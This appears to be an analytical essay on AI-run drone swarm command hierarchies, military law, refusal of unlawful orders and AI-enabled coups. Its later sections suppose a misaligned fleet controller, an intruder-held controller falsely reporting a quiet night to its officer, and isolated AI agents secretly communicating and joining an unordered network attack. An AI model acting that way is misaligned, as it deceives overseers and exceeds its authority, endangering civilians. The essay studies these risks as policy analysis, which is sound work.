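Russian engineers have built a system that takes spoken or typed orders for groups of ground robots and drones. According to CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* (2026), which relays a report by the state news agency TASS, the software recognises the order and checks whether the robots can carry it out. After several such checks, it divides the mission among the machines and waits for the operator to confirm the plan by hand. The operator can follow the robots' progress, stop the mission or give them new targets.

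The operator who confirms the plan seems to be the same person who gave the order. The software has taken over the interpretation, feasibility checks and allocation that a human subordinate would otherwise have done, and the operator checks the result. A person does appear to stay in the loop, but only at the top of this small hierarchy, with nobody in the middle.

The commander who wrote the order can still usefully confirm the plan, because she knows what she meant. An officer further down the chain of command would have to judge the plan without having written the order.

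The evidence for the system is thin. TASS did not name the company that developed it, and the developers gave no figures for the number of robots, the accuracy of the speech recognition or how often operators reject a plan. The requirement to confirm might also prove unworkable under heavy jamming, and removing it would presumably take only a small software change.

### The companies' roles in the Pentagon's contest

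Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on a team led by Applied Intuition in the orchestrator contest, and cites a document that describes its part as only translating commands. That limit seems to offer another safeguard, but DroneDJ reports that the proposal called this part the "mission control" element, which sounds much more powerful than translation.

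Other companies accepted broader roles, or none:

| Company | Reported part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Translates commands for Applied Intuition's team | Selected as part of the team |
| SpaceX and xAI | Work together on the whole project | Selected |
| Palantir | Not reported | Selected |
| Google | Not reported | Advanced, then withdrew |
| Anthropic | Submitted a proposal | Not selected |

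The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes the broader role of SpaceX and xAI. It also reports that several defence officials were concerned and wanted generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to translate commands and not to control how the drones behave.

Google officially left because of a lack of resources, according to Newspim's *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted its proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Newspim adds that Anthropic believed the proposal respected those limits. That belief is hard to assess without seeing the proposal, but it suggests that even a company opposed to fully autonomous weapons can find voice control of a swarm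 acceptable.

Limiting OpenAI's role may make the system safer, since an unreliable language model would have less control over the drones, but it does little to keep officers in the middle. If OpenAI's model translates the colonel's order and another company's planner divides it among the groups, two programs do the work instead of one, and there is still no captain between them.

The principle OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced for a separate agreement with the Pentagon leaves the same gap. It requires "human responsibility for the use of force", and Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", where "levels" means amounts of judgment, not echelons. One responsible officer above a fleet of any size could satisfy both requirements if her judgment was sufficient.

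### A new human headquarters

The Pentagon planned a large new headquarters staffed by people while contractors worked on software to reduce the number of operators. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. An officer with four stars, the highest rank normally in use, will lead the command, which will have some of the powers of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also announced new military specialties, saying that people who work with autonomous systems need "institutional knowledge and career paths". Each service will set up its own subordinate command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

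By early December the command was still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November from the temporary team that is setting it up, called Project Agincourt. The memo set these dates:

- 4 December 2026 for guidance to the forces and instructions on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026 for talks with Congress about the command's powers
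- 7 January 2027 for nominating its first permanent commander
- 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command

Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind. A Senate committee proposed a similar one in June, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. But Congress was still negotiating the annual defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The start-up money is also uncertain because it depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

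The new headquarters is separate from a smaller one of the same name, which U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced in April for Southern Command's own region.

If the plan succeeds, it will create posts for people, but not the ones that software might fill. The approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable drones and adapt them quickly. Together with the new career paths, this covers equipment, training and personnel, which are parts of an officer's work that software doesn't take over. Nothing in the mission puts an officer between a fleet controller and its groups, so the Pentagon could have many more people working on drones and still have nobody at the middle levels during a battle.

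### Did anyone hold the group controller's post before?

The question may rest on a false comparison between a group controller and a human commander. The controller directs eight or ten cheap drones, many of which do the work of a shell or a missile. No captain ever commanded a salvo of shells in flight, so a machine that does this has not taken over a captain's job.

Whether this is right depends on what the drones replaced. An officer might have guarded the 60-kilometre coast in one of three ways before she had a fleet controller with three groups of eight drones.

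| What she had before | Who was in the middle | Posts that the new system could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery | Officers who directed the guns, but nobody who commanded the shells | Few, unless the guns go too |
| 24 drones with human pilots | Perhaps three section leaders with eight pilots each | 24 pilots and three leaders |
| Three platoons in observation posts | Three lieutenants and 6 to 12 squad leaders | All of them, if the soldiers leave |

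The objection is strongest for artillery, where the Pentagon's own word "consumable" fits well, but even there the objection isn't completely right. People in an artillery battery decide how many guns should fire at each target. A group controller that divides targets among armed drones takes over some of that work, although it doesn't command anything that used to have a commander.

For drones with human pilots, the objection is only partly right. In this example, the group controller replaces a section leader by coordinating his eight drones, and he loses his post indirectly, because he has no pilots left to lead. Ukraine's forces already have units of human pilots with their own commanders, so the example could become real if they adopted such software. But drones still need people to charge, arm and launch them. If six technicians replaced the 24 pilots, they would probably need a leader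 too, so the number of section leaders might fall from three to one.

The objection fails for the three platoons, because each group controller now has exactly the 20-kilometre sector that a lieutenant was responsible for. This would be a real case of abolished posts, and it is the case that the diagram of a swarm of swarms suggests. There seems to be no public example of it.

The closest thing to an example of swarms displacing mid-level commanders is a round of cuts in the U.S. Army. At a May 2025 hearing, a senator said that the Army had just announced plans to reduce headquarters, consolidate commands and speed up new technologies (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). But the plans also covered purchases of vehicles and aircraft, and the senator didn't link the loss of any headquarters to swarm software. Armies cut headquarters for many reasons, including money.

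The objection also overlooks the posts that an army would have had to create if people directed the drones individually. In an interview with Roght (2017), *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre said that a person who directs vehicles one by one can control fewer than ten. But if she gives a single task to a whole swarm, it makes little difference to her whether it contains 50 drones or 1,000.

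That removes the need for leaders inside the swarm, but not for leaders above several swarms. Suppose a person can direct about as many swarms as single vehicles, say six. An army with 36 swarms of 50 drones would need six such people and a seventh to direct them. If fleet controllers did the work of the six, one person could direct all 1,800 drones. The army would need six fewer commanders, although nobody would have lost an existing post.

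On present evidence, this second outcome is the most common of the three. RISE showed it in a large exercise, and the trials on Salisbury Plain showed it on a very small scale, when software divided the search among six drones that had no human section leader. The orchestrator and AMORPHOUS are meant to extend it. It is also the easiest to miss, because no officer is dismissed.

### When an officer only confirms

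There is less evidence than one might expect for the third outcome, in which an officer keeps her post but only confirms decisions. Neither the Russian operator nor Auterion's is in the middle of the chain of command, and neither merely approves someone else's decision, since the first confirms a plan for her own order and the second chose the targets before authorising the attack. But an army could easily produce this outcome by accident if it put officers between machine tiers without giving them enough time to do more than confirm.

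Suppose a captain sits between the fleet controller and the three groups on the coast and must approve every change. After three drones are lost, the fleet controller proposes new stretches for the remaining 21. If she spends 15 seconds on each, she needs five and a quarter minutes, close to the six-minute limit on gaps in the watch. If she approves the whole plan in 15 seconds, she has about 0.7 seconds for each drone, too little to notice that the software is moving drones from the beaches to the cliffs.

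The commander could do better by checking only what matters most, such as the beaches, or by setting rules in advance and letting the software handle changes that stay within them. She would then make fewer decisions but have time to think about them. This requires a display that highlights the important changes, and someone has to choose which ones count as important.

An organisation chart would show the captain's post as filled in every case. Logs of how often she changed a plan would reveal more, but would not be conclusive, because a captain with an excellent planner would rarely need to change anything. A better test would be to slip bad plans into an exercise and count how many she catches. If she approved nearly all of them, the fleet controller would be in command in practice, even though she still held the post.

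## What is lost if no officer in between can refuse an order or answer for it?

When an order passes only through machines, no officer along the way can refuse it, and if it leads to a crime, a court has fewer people to try. The loss is real but smaller than it sounds, because human officers often carry out unlawful orders and courts rarely convict the people who gave them. Limits built into the software could replace some of the refusals, but software can't be held responsible for what happened.

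The loss is greatest when a colonel or a minister gives the order directly to a fleet controller, since nobody further down can refuse it.

### The duty to refuse

Soldiers have to obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful. The main exception is a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. A soldier who carries out such an order commits the crime herself. Under the U.S. Manual for Courts-Martial, her orders are no defence if she knew they were unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule, though the United States has not joined the treaty.

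An Israeli case from 1956 shows what this duty can and can't do. A battalion commander in the border police ordered his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after a curfew in several Arab villages. Many villagers were still away at work when the curfew began and had not heard of it. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly 50 of them. Officers given the same order for nearby villages mostly let the workers go home. In 1958, a court convicted eight of the men. It compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it, and held that a soldier must refuse to obey.

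The same order led to a massacre in one village but not in most of the others because different people received it. Identical group controllers would probably have acted the same way in every village.

An order can also become unlawful as it passes down the chain of command. Suppose the colonel at the river orders fire on a farmhouse that she believes is an enemy post, but the captain can see children in the yard. The colonel has made an honest mistake, but the captain would commit a crime by firing. By refusing, the captain stops the attack and gives the colonel new information. A group controller could do some of this if it could recognise children and had a way to report them, an engineering problem that may be solvable.

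The duty to refuse an unlawful order is hard to transfer to a machine. It depends on someone who can understand what an order means, knows that it is wrong and has something to lose by obeying. A controller that rejects an order because of a rule in its software is working as designed, and nobody can court-martial it if it fails to reject one. The legal test also relies on ordinary sense because legislators cannot list every atrocity in advance, and programmers cannot do so either.

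The duty to refuse an order is narrower than people often assume. A lieutenant would have to refuse if the officer on the 60-kilometre coast ordered an attack on boats full of refugees, but he would probably have to obey an order to attack a boat in fog that had ignored a warning, whatever his doubts.

### Answering for subordinates

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. The Rome Statute requires for this that forces under a commander's effective control committed a crime, that she knew or should have known about it, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or have it investigated.

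The doctrine's most famous defendant is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops killed many thousands of civilians in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. An American military commission sentenced him to death, although his lawyers argued that he had not ordered the killings and that the American advance had cut him off from many of his troops. The Rome Statute requires effective control, which would give a commander in his position a better defence. It might also help an officer whose drones did something terrible while jamming had cut her link to them.

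Command responsibility does not work well with machine subordinates, because it depends on a subordinate committing a crime, and software can't form criminal intent. If a group controller misclassifies fishermen as raiders and its drones kill them, no subordinate has committed a war crime, so the officer can't be guilty of failing to prevent one.

A prosecutor could still charge the officer with committing the crime herself, but that is harder to prove. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge to convict someone of committing a crime directly, whereas a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she should have known about them. Suppose an officer ignores a week of reports that her software controllers keep misidentifying boats. If the controllers were lieutenants who were deliberately shooting fishermen, the court might convict her because she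 should have known. Since they are software, it would probably need proof that she meant the fishermen to die or knew that they would. National law can fill some of this gap by punishing negligence.

The doctrine applies at each echelon. A brigade with three battalions, nine companies and 27 platoons has 40 commanders, each answerable for the people under them. The hierarchy of 1,000 drones described earlier might have one person above all its controllers.

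In practice, though, a chain of 40 answerable commanders rarely produces that many convictions. After U.S. soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, courts-martial convicted only William Calley, a platoon leader. A military jury acquitted his company commander. In the Kafr Qasim case, the brigade commander paid a fine of ten prutot, about a cent. A fair comparison has to measure the machine hierarchy against this record rather than against written doctrine.

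### Directive 3000.09 and orders from machines

The main U.S. policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that any weapon system with autonomous functions must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The Pentagon left the phrase about human judgment unchanged when it revised the directive in 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgment, not that anyone at a particular echelon do so.

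The directive's definitions matter more when a machine gives the order. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive defines an operator as "a person", so a fleet controller can't be one. If the fleet controller picks a boat and orders a drone to attack it, no operator has selected the target. The drone and the controller together therefore look like an autonomous weapon, even though the drone alone only carried out an order.

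An officer who names only a type of target, as in an order to stop any small boat that ignores a warning, still leaves the selection to the software. The directive counts a particular flotilla as a specific group, but not a class of vessel.

This classification matters because three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces use them. The deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended missions differ substantially. Putting a fleet controller above already approved drones would presumably count as such a change.

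The weapons must also finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from an operator. Since the operator has to be a person, a jammed group that ran past its limits couldn't satisfy the rule by getting input from its fleet controller.

Some machine hierarchies could avoid the senior review, because the directive exempts systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects, as long as a human supervises and can intervene. An American carrier drone that assigned its interceptors to incoming drones might qualify for this exemption.

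The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. A fleet controller in a truck carries no weapon, so the Pentagon might review the armed drones but not the software that chooses their targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for treating the software "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then clearly cover fleet controllers.

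A draft of the annual defence bill in the House of Representatives would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A fleet controller has at least that much influence on such decisions.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version seems to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

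The memorandum defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a machine can't be a link in it. The chain on the coast ends with the officer who gives the order, and the 24 drones and four controllers act under her authority. The definition settles who holds authority, but there is still no person below her.

The Pentagon's plans for targeting point towards fewer human decisions. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's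 AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, since the official described current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But a captain who receives an order can prevent the action by doing nothing, while a person who monitors an action has to notice that something is wrong and stop it in time.

### The human check that fell out of the UN draft

UN negotiators have spent years working on international rules for autonomous weapons. By late September 2026, the United States and Russia had gotten several safeguards removed from the draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. One would have required a human to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. Others would have required the weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably".

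The verification rule would have put a person between the fleet controller that picks a boat and the drone that attacks it. It wouldn't have restored the officers in between, because one person beside the fleet controller could have verified all the targets as fast as the software produced them. But it was the only deleted safeguard that would have given a human a chance to refuse each attack. The text was still a draft at that point, and a growing number of states want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

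### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict or control what they do. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and found nobody who could fairly answer for a war crime by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, the commander can't control which targets it picks, and punishing the machine is meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.

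The usual reply is that the human who launches the system answers for everything it does. U.S. Army doctrine already holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and the memorandum's definition of the chain of command fits this well. On this view, there is no gap in responsibility, because it never leaves the officer.

Whether that is fair depends on why something went wrong. Suppose a drone on the coast kills the crew of a lifeboat that the software misclassified as a raider.

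| What happened beforehand | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| The officer knew from tests that the software confused the two | The officer |
| The testers skipped the tests and told her it was reliable | The testers |
| Everyone was careful, and nobody could have foreseen the error | Nobody |
| The officer, the testers and the programmers each made a small mistake | All of them, though perhaps nobody enough for a conviction |

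There is no gap in the top two rows. The third row is not unique to machines, since a human captain can also make a reasonable mistake, which the law generally doesn't punish. The fourth is the most troubling for a hierarchy with many tiers. A restriction can lose its meaning in any of the 28 translations between the officer and her 24 drones, and different companies may have written the software for each tier.

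Making the officer answer for all four would work for some purposes but not others. In June 2017 the American destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship while its captain was asleep in his cabin, and seven sailors drowned. The Navy removed him from command but later dropped the criminal charges against him. An army could likewise end the career of the officer above a swarm without proving that she meant harm. That risk would give her a strong reason to demand test results before launching anything. Sending her to prison for an error that nobody could have foreseen would be much harder to defend, and an army that tried might be using her as a scapegoat.

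The reply is right about who should answer for the swarm, at least within the army, but holding that officer responsible doesn't replace what the officers in the middle contributed. An inquiry into a brigade can question dozens of people who saw the orders, some of whom have reason to tell the truth about their superiors, while an inquiry into the swarm has only the officer and the logs.

Having people in the chain of command doesn't prevent terrible mistakes either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, opening with his own Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. As he concedes in the title, soldiers with judgment also kill the wrong people. But they can be questioned, and some later write about what they did.

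### Refusal as a check on power

Refusal also limits what a ruler can do. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers declined, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work, though. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but his troops went in under another commander.

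Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do the work of those others. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems built with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar worry about drones in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagined that a handful of people could turn an enormous drone swarm on their own country, with AI on each drone and a more powerful AI coordinating them all.

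The argument applies to anyone or anything that controls the top of a machine hierarchy. A ruler who orders the fleet controller to fire on a crowd has no captains to persuade. An intruder who has stolen an officer's credentials doesn't have to convincingly impersonate her to people who have known her for years. A misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) acting as the fleet controller would not have to win over any soldiers.

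Officers in the middle of a chain of command can weaken or stop an illegal order by refusing it. Suppose a colonel attempting a coup sends an illegal order through three battalion commanders to nine captains, and each of these 12 officers has an independent 10% chance of refusing. At least one will refuse about 72% of the time. On average, 81% of the companies still carry out the order, so most refusals only weaken the coup. But about 31% of the time, the colonel loses at least a third of her companies, which could easily ruin it.

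If copies of one program replace the officers, and the program has the same 10% chance of rejecting the order, the copies will all accept it or all reject it. The colonel loses every company 10% of the time and none the other 90%, so her chance of losing at least a third falls from 31% to 10%.

The comparison overstates how well human officers work as a check, because they watch each other and their decisions are not independent. It also overstates how well the software does, because the colonel could privately try different wordings on a copy of the program until it accepted one. She couldn't rehearse a coup on her battalion commanders without a serious risk that one would report her.

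Today's swarms still need some consent from subordinates, because people have to charge, arm and launch the drones. This check is weaker than it appears, because a technician who loads a drone may not know what order it will receive hours later. The drivers who carried Ukraine's drones to the Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb did not know what was in their trucks.

The U.S. also has the fewest rules where this danger is greatest. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the 2023 version doesn't apply to the CIA, and that no government-wide policy covered law enforcement or border control. If a border agency ran the 24 drones on the coast, the directive wouldn't apply to them.

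### One compromised controller or one compromised drone

The damage an intruder can do depends on which machine he takes over. With the drones and permissions from the coast, the difference looks like this:

| Machine under the intruder's control | Drones | Coast affected | Weapon releases | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 1 | 2.5 km | At most 1 | Its group controller |
| A group controller | 8 | 20 km | 2 | The fleet controller |
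| The fleet controller | 24 | 60 km | 6 | The officer |

The last column is the most worrying. A group controller can compare a strange drone with the seven others, but the officer learns most of what she knows about the swarm from the fleet controller. An intruder who takes over the fleet controller can report a quiet night to her while the drones attack fishing boats. In a brigade, a captain who received a bizarre order, or a neighbouring captain, could call the colonel to check.

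If only software enforces the limit of six releases, the intruder could also raise it. Limits fixed in the drone itself would still hold.

Higher tiers don't necessarily add more to the average damage than lower ones. Suppose every machine has a 1% chance of falling to an intruder. The drones themselves then account for an average loss of 24 × 1 × 1%, or 0.24 drones. The three group controllers add 3 × 8 × 1%, and the fleet controller adds 1 × 24 × 1%, which are also 0.24 each. But an intruder will target the fleet controller rather than choose at random, because taking it gives him all 24 drones. The defenders, however, can guard one fleet controller in a truck far better than 24 cheap drones over the sea.

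That defence is weaker if all three group controllers run the same program, because a flaw that lets an intruder into one also lets him into the others. He may then not need to break into the fleet controller.

After the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter on the planned update to the directive that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste (Gallego, 2026). The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident there, so the adversary would gain even if the drones did little military damage. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. His letter offers no example of such an attack, but the motive he describes is plausible.

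### Machines that refuse

The best reply to the argument about coups is that engineers can build machines to refuse orders. Drones could reject any order to fire inside their own country's cities. Group controllers could require signatures from two officials in different branches of government before accepting certain orders. Such machines might refuse more reliably than people, because threats of prison, threats against family and offers of promotion don't work on them. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup and having several bodies share oversight of them.

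A ruler could order engineers to remove the limits, but that would take time and require their cooperation, so the engineers would hold part of the check that officers once provided. That check would be weaker if three engineers could change every drone overnight with one update, and stronger if changes needed approval from people who don't report to the ruler.

Current American policy makes it harder for manufacturers to refuse. The Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Under the June memorandum, no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI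 system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Soldiers in battle can't rely on a weapon that a company might switch off, and few people would want company executives to decide which wars their country may fight. But requiring orders to be lawful is a weak limit if the person giving the order also decides what is lawful. A limit set by the legislature and checked by an independent body would avoid both problems, though no such arrangement seems to exist for drone swarms.

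Machines that can refuse orders would also make mistakes. Software with strict rules tends to reject some harmless orders too, as the tests of signed requirements for office agents showed. An enemy could exploit this. If drones refused to fire near anything that looked like a hospital, the enemy could protect its trucks by painting red crosses on them. The crosses might fool a captain as well, but she could become suspicious if she saw the same truck drive past twice.

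Fixed limits work best against orders that are always wrong, such as an order to bomb the capital's parliament. The order at Kafr Qasim would have been much harder to rule out in advance, because curfews and permission to fire can both be lawful. The crime was applying them to people who couldn't have known about the curfew.

Logs are another proposed substitute. A good log records which machine gave which order and when, and is more reliable than a frightened lieutenant's memory. It can help a court find the person at fault, and a ruler who expects a trial may hesitate, though plotters whose coup succeeded would choose the judges. But a log can't stop an order from being carried out, and an intruder who controls the fleet controller may also control its log. Immediately sending copies to a court or an inspector outside the chain of command would help protect the record, as long as the drones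 had a link.

### How often people refuse

Defenders of machine hierarchies can fairly say that human subordinates often obey. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 people kept giving a protesting stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting, because a scientist told them to.

People in the middle of a chain of command may be less likely to refuse an order than those who carry it out. In a variation of Milgram's experiment, 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end when they only helped with a related task and another person pressed the switch. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann (1974) found that 54% of people who passed on the order obeyed fully, compared with 28% of those who gave the shocks. A captain who relays an order to a platoon resembles the people who passed it on, so an extra human level of command may add less protection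 than an extra human at the trigger.

The subjects in these experiments were civilians in a laboratory, who had no training in the law of war and faced no punishment for refusing. Soldiers have more training but also much more to lose by refusing. The experiments are decent evidence that obedience is common and that distance makes it easier, but not of how often officers would refuse an order.

Even so, low rates of refusal can matter. If each officer had a 10% chance of refusing, the colonel in the plot would run a 31% risk of losing a third of her companies. Milgram found that only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting when two of his confederates, posing as participants, refused to go on. One captain's refusal could therefore spread to others. A group controller that rejected an order would not influence its neighbours unless somebody had designed it to.

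### Would machine subordinates restrain one another?

Officers who can talk to each other may talk each other out of a crime. AI agents that can exchange messages might do the same, or they might persuade each other to take part. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 AI agents that are supposed to be isolated from each other might find a way to communicate, and 600 of them might join an attack on a computer network that nobody told them to attack.

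Such a result would suggest that having many machine subordinates does not provide the same safeguard as having many officers, because the 400 agents that stayed out would not have prevented the attack.

But no human would have ordered the attack, so it would not be evidence that machines obey unlawful orders. The agents would have exceeded their authority, which is closer to a mutiny than to a massacre under orders. The other 400 would count as having refused only if their logs showed that they had considered the attack and decided against it, since some might have been busy with something else or never seen the messages.

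A group controller that can only divide a coastline among eight drones couldn't plan such an attack. The danger applies more to fleet controllers that use large language models to interpret orders, especially if the tiers below run similar models and can exchange messages freely. An officer who relied on the lower tiers to stop a misaligned fleet controller would need to test whether they ever stop one.
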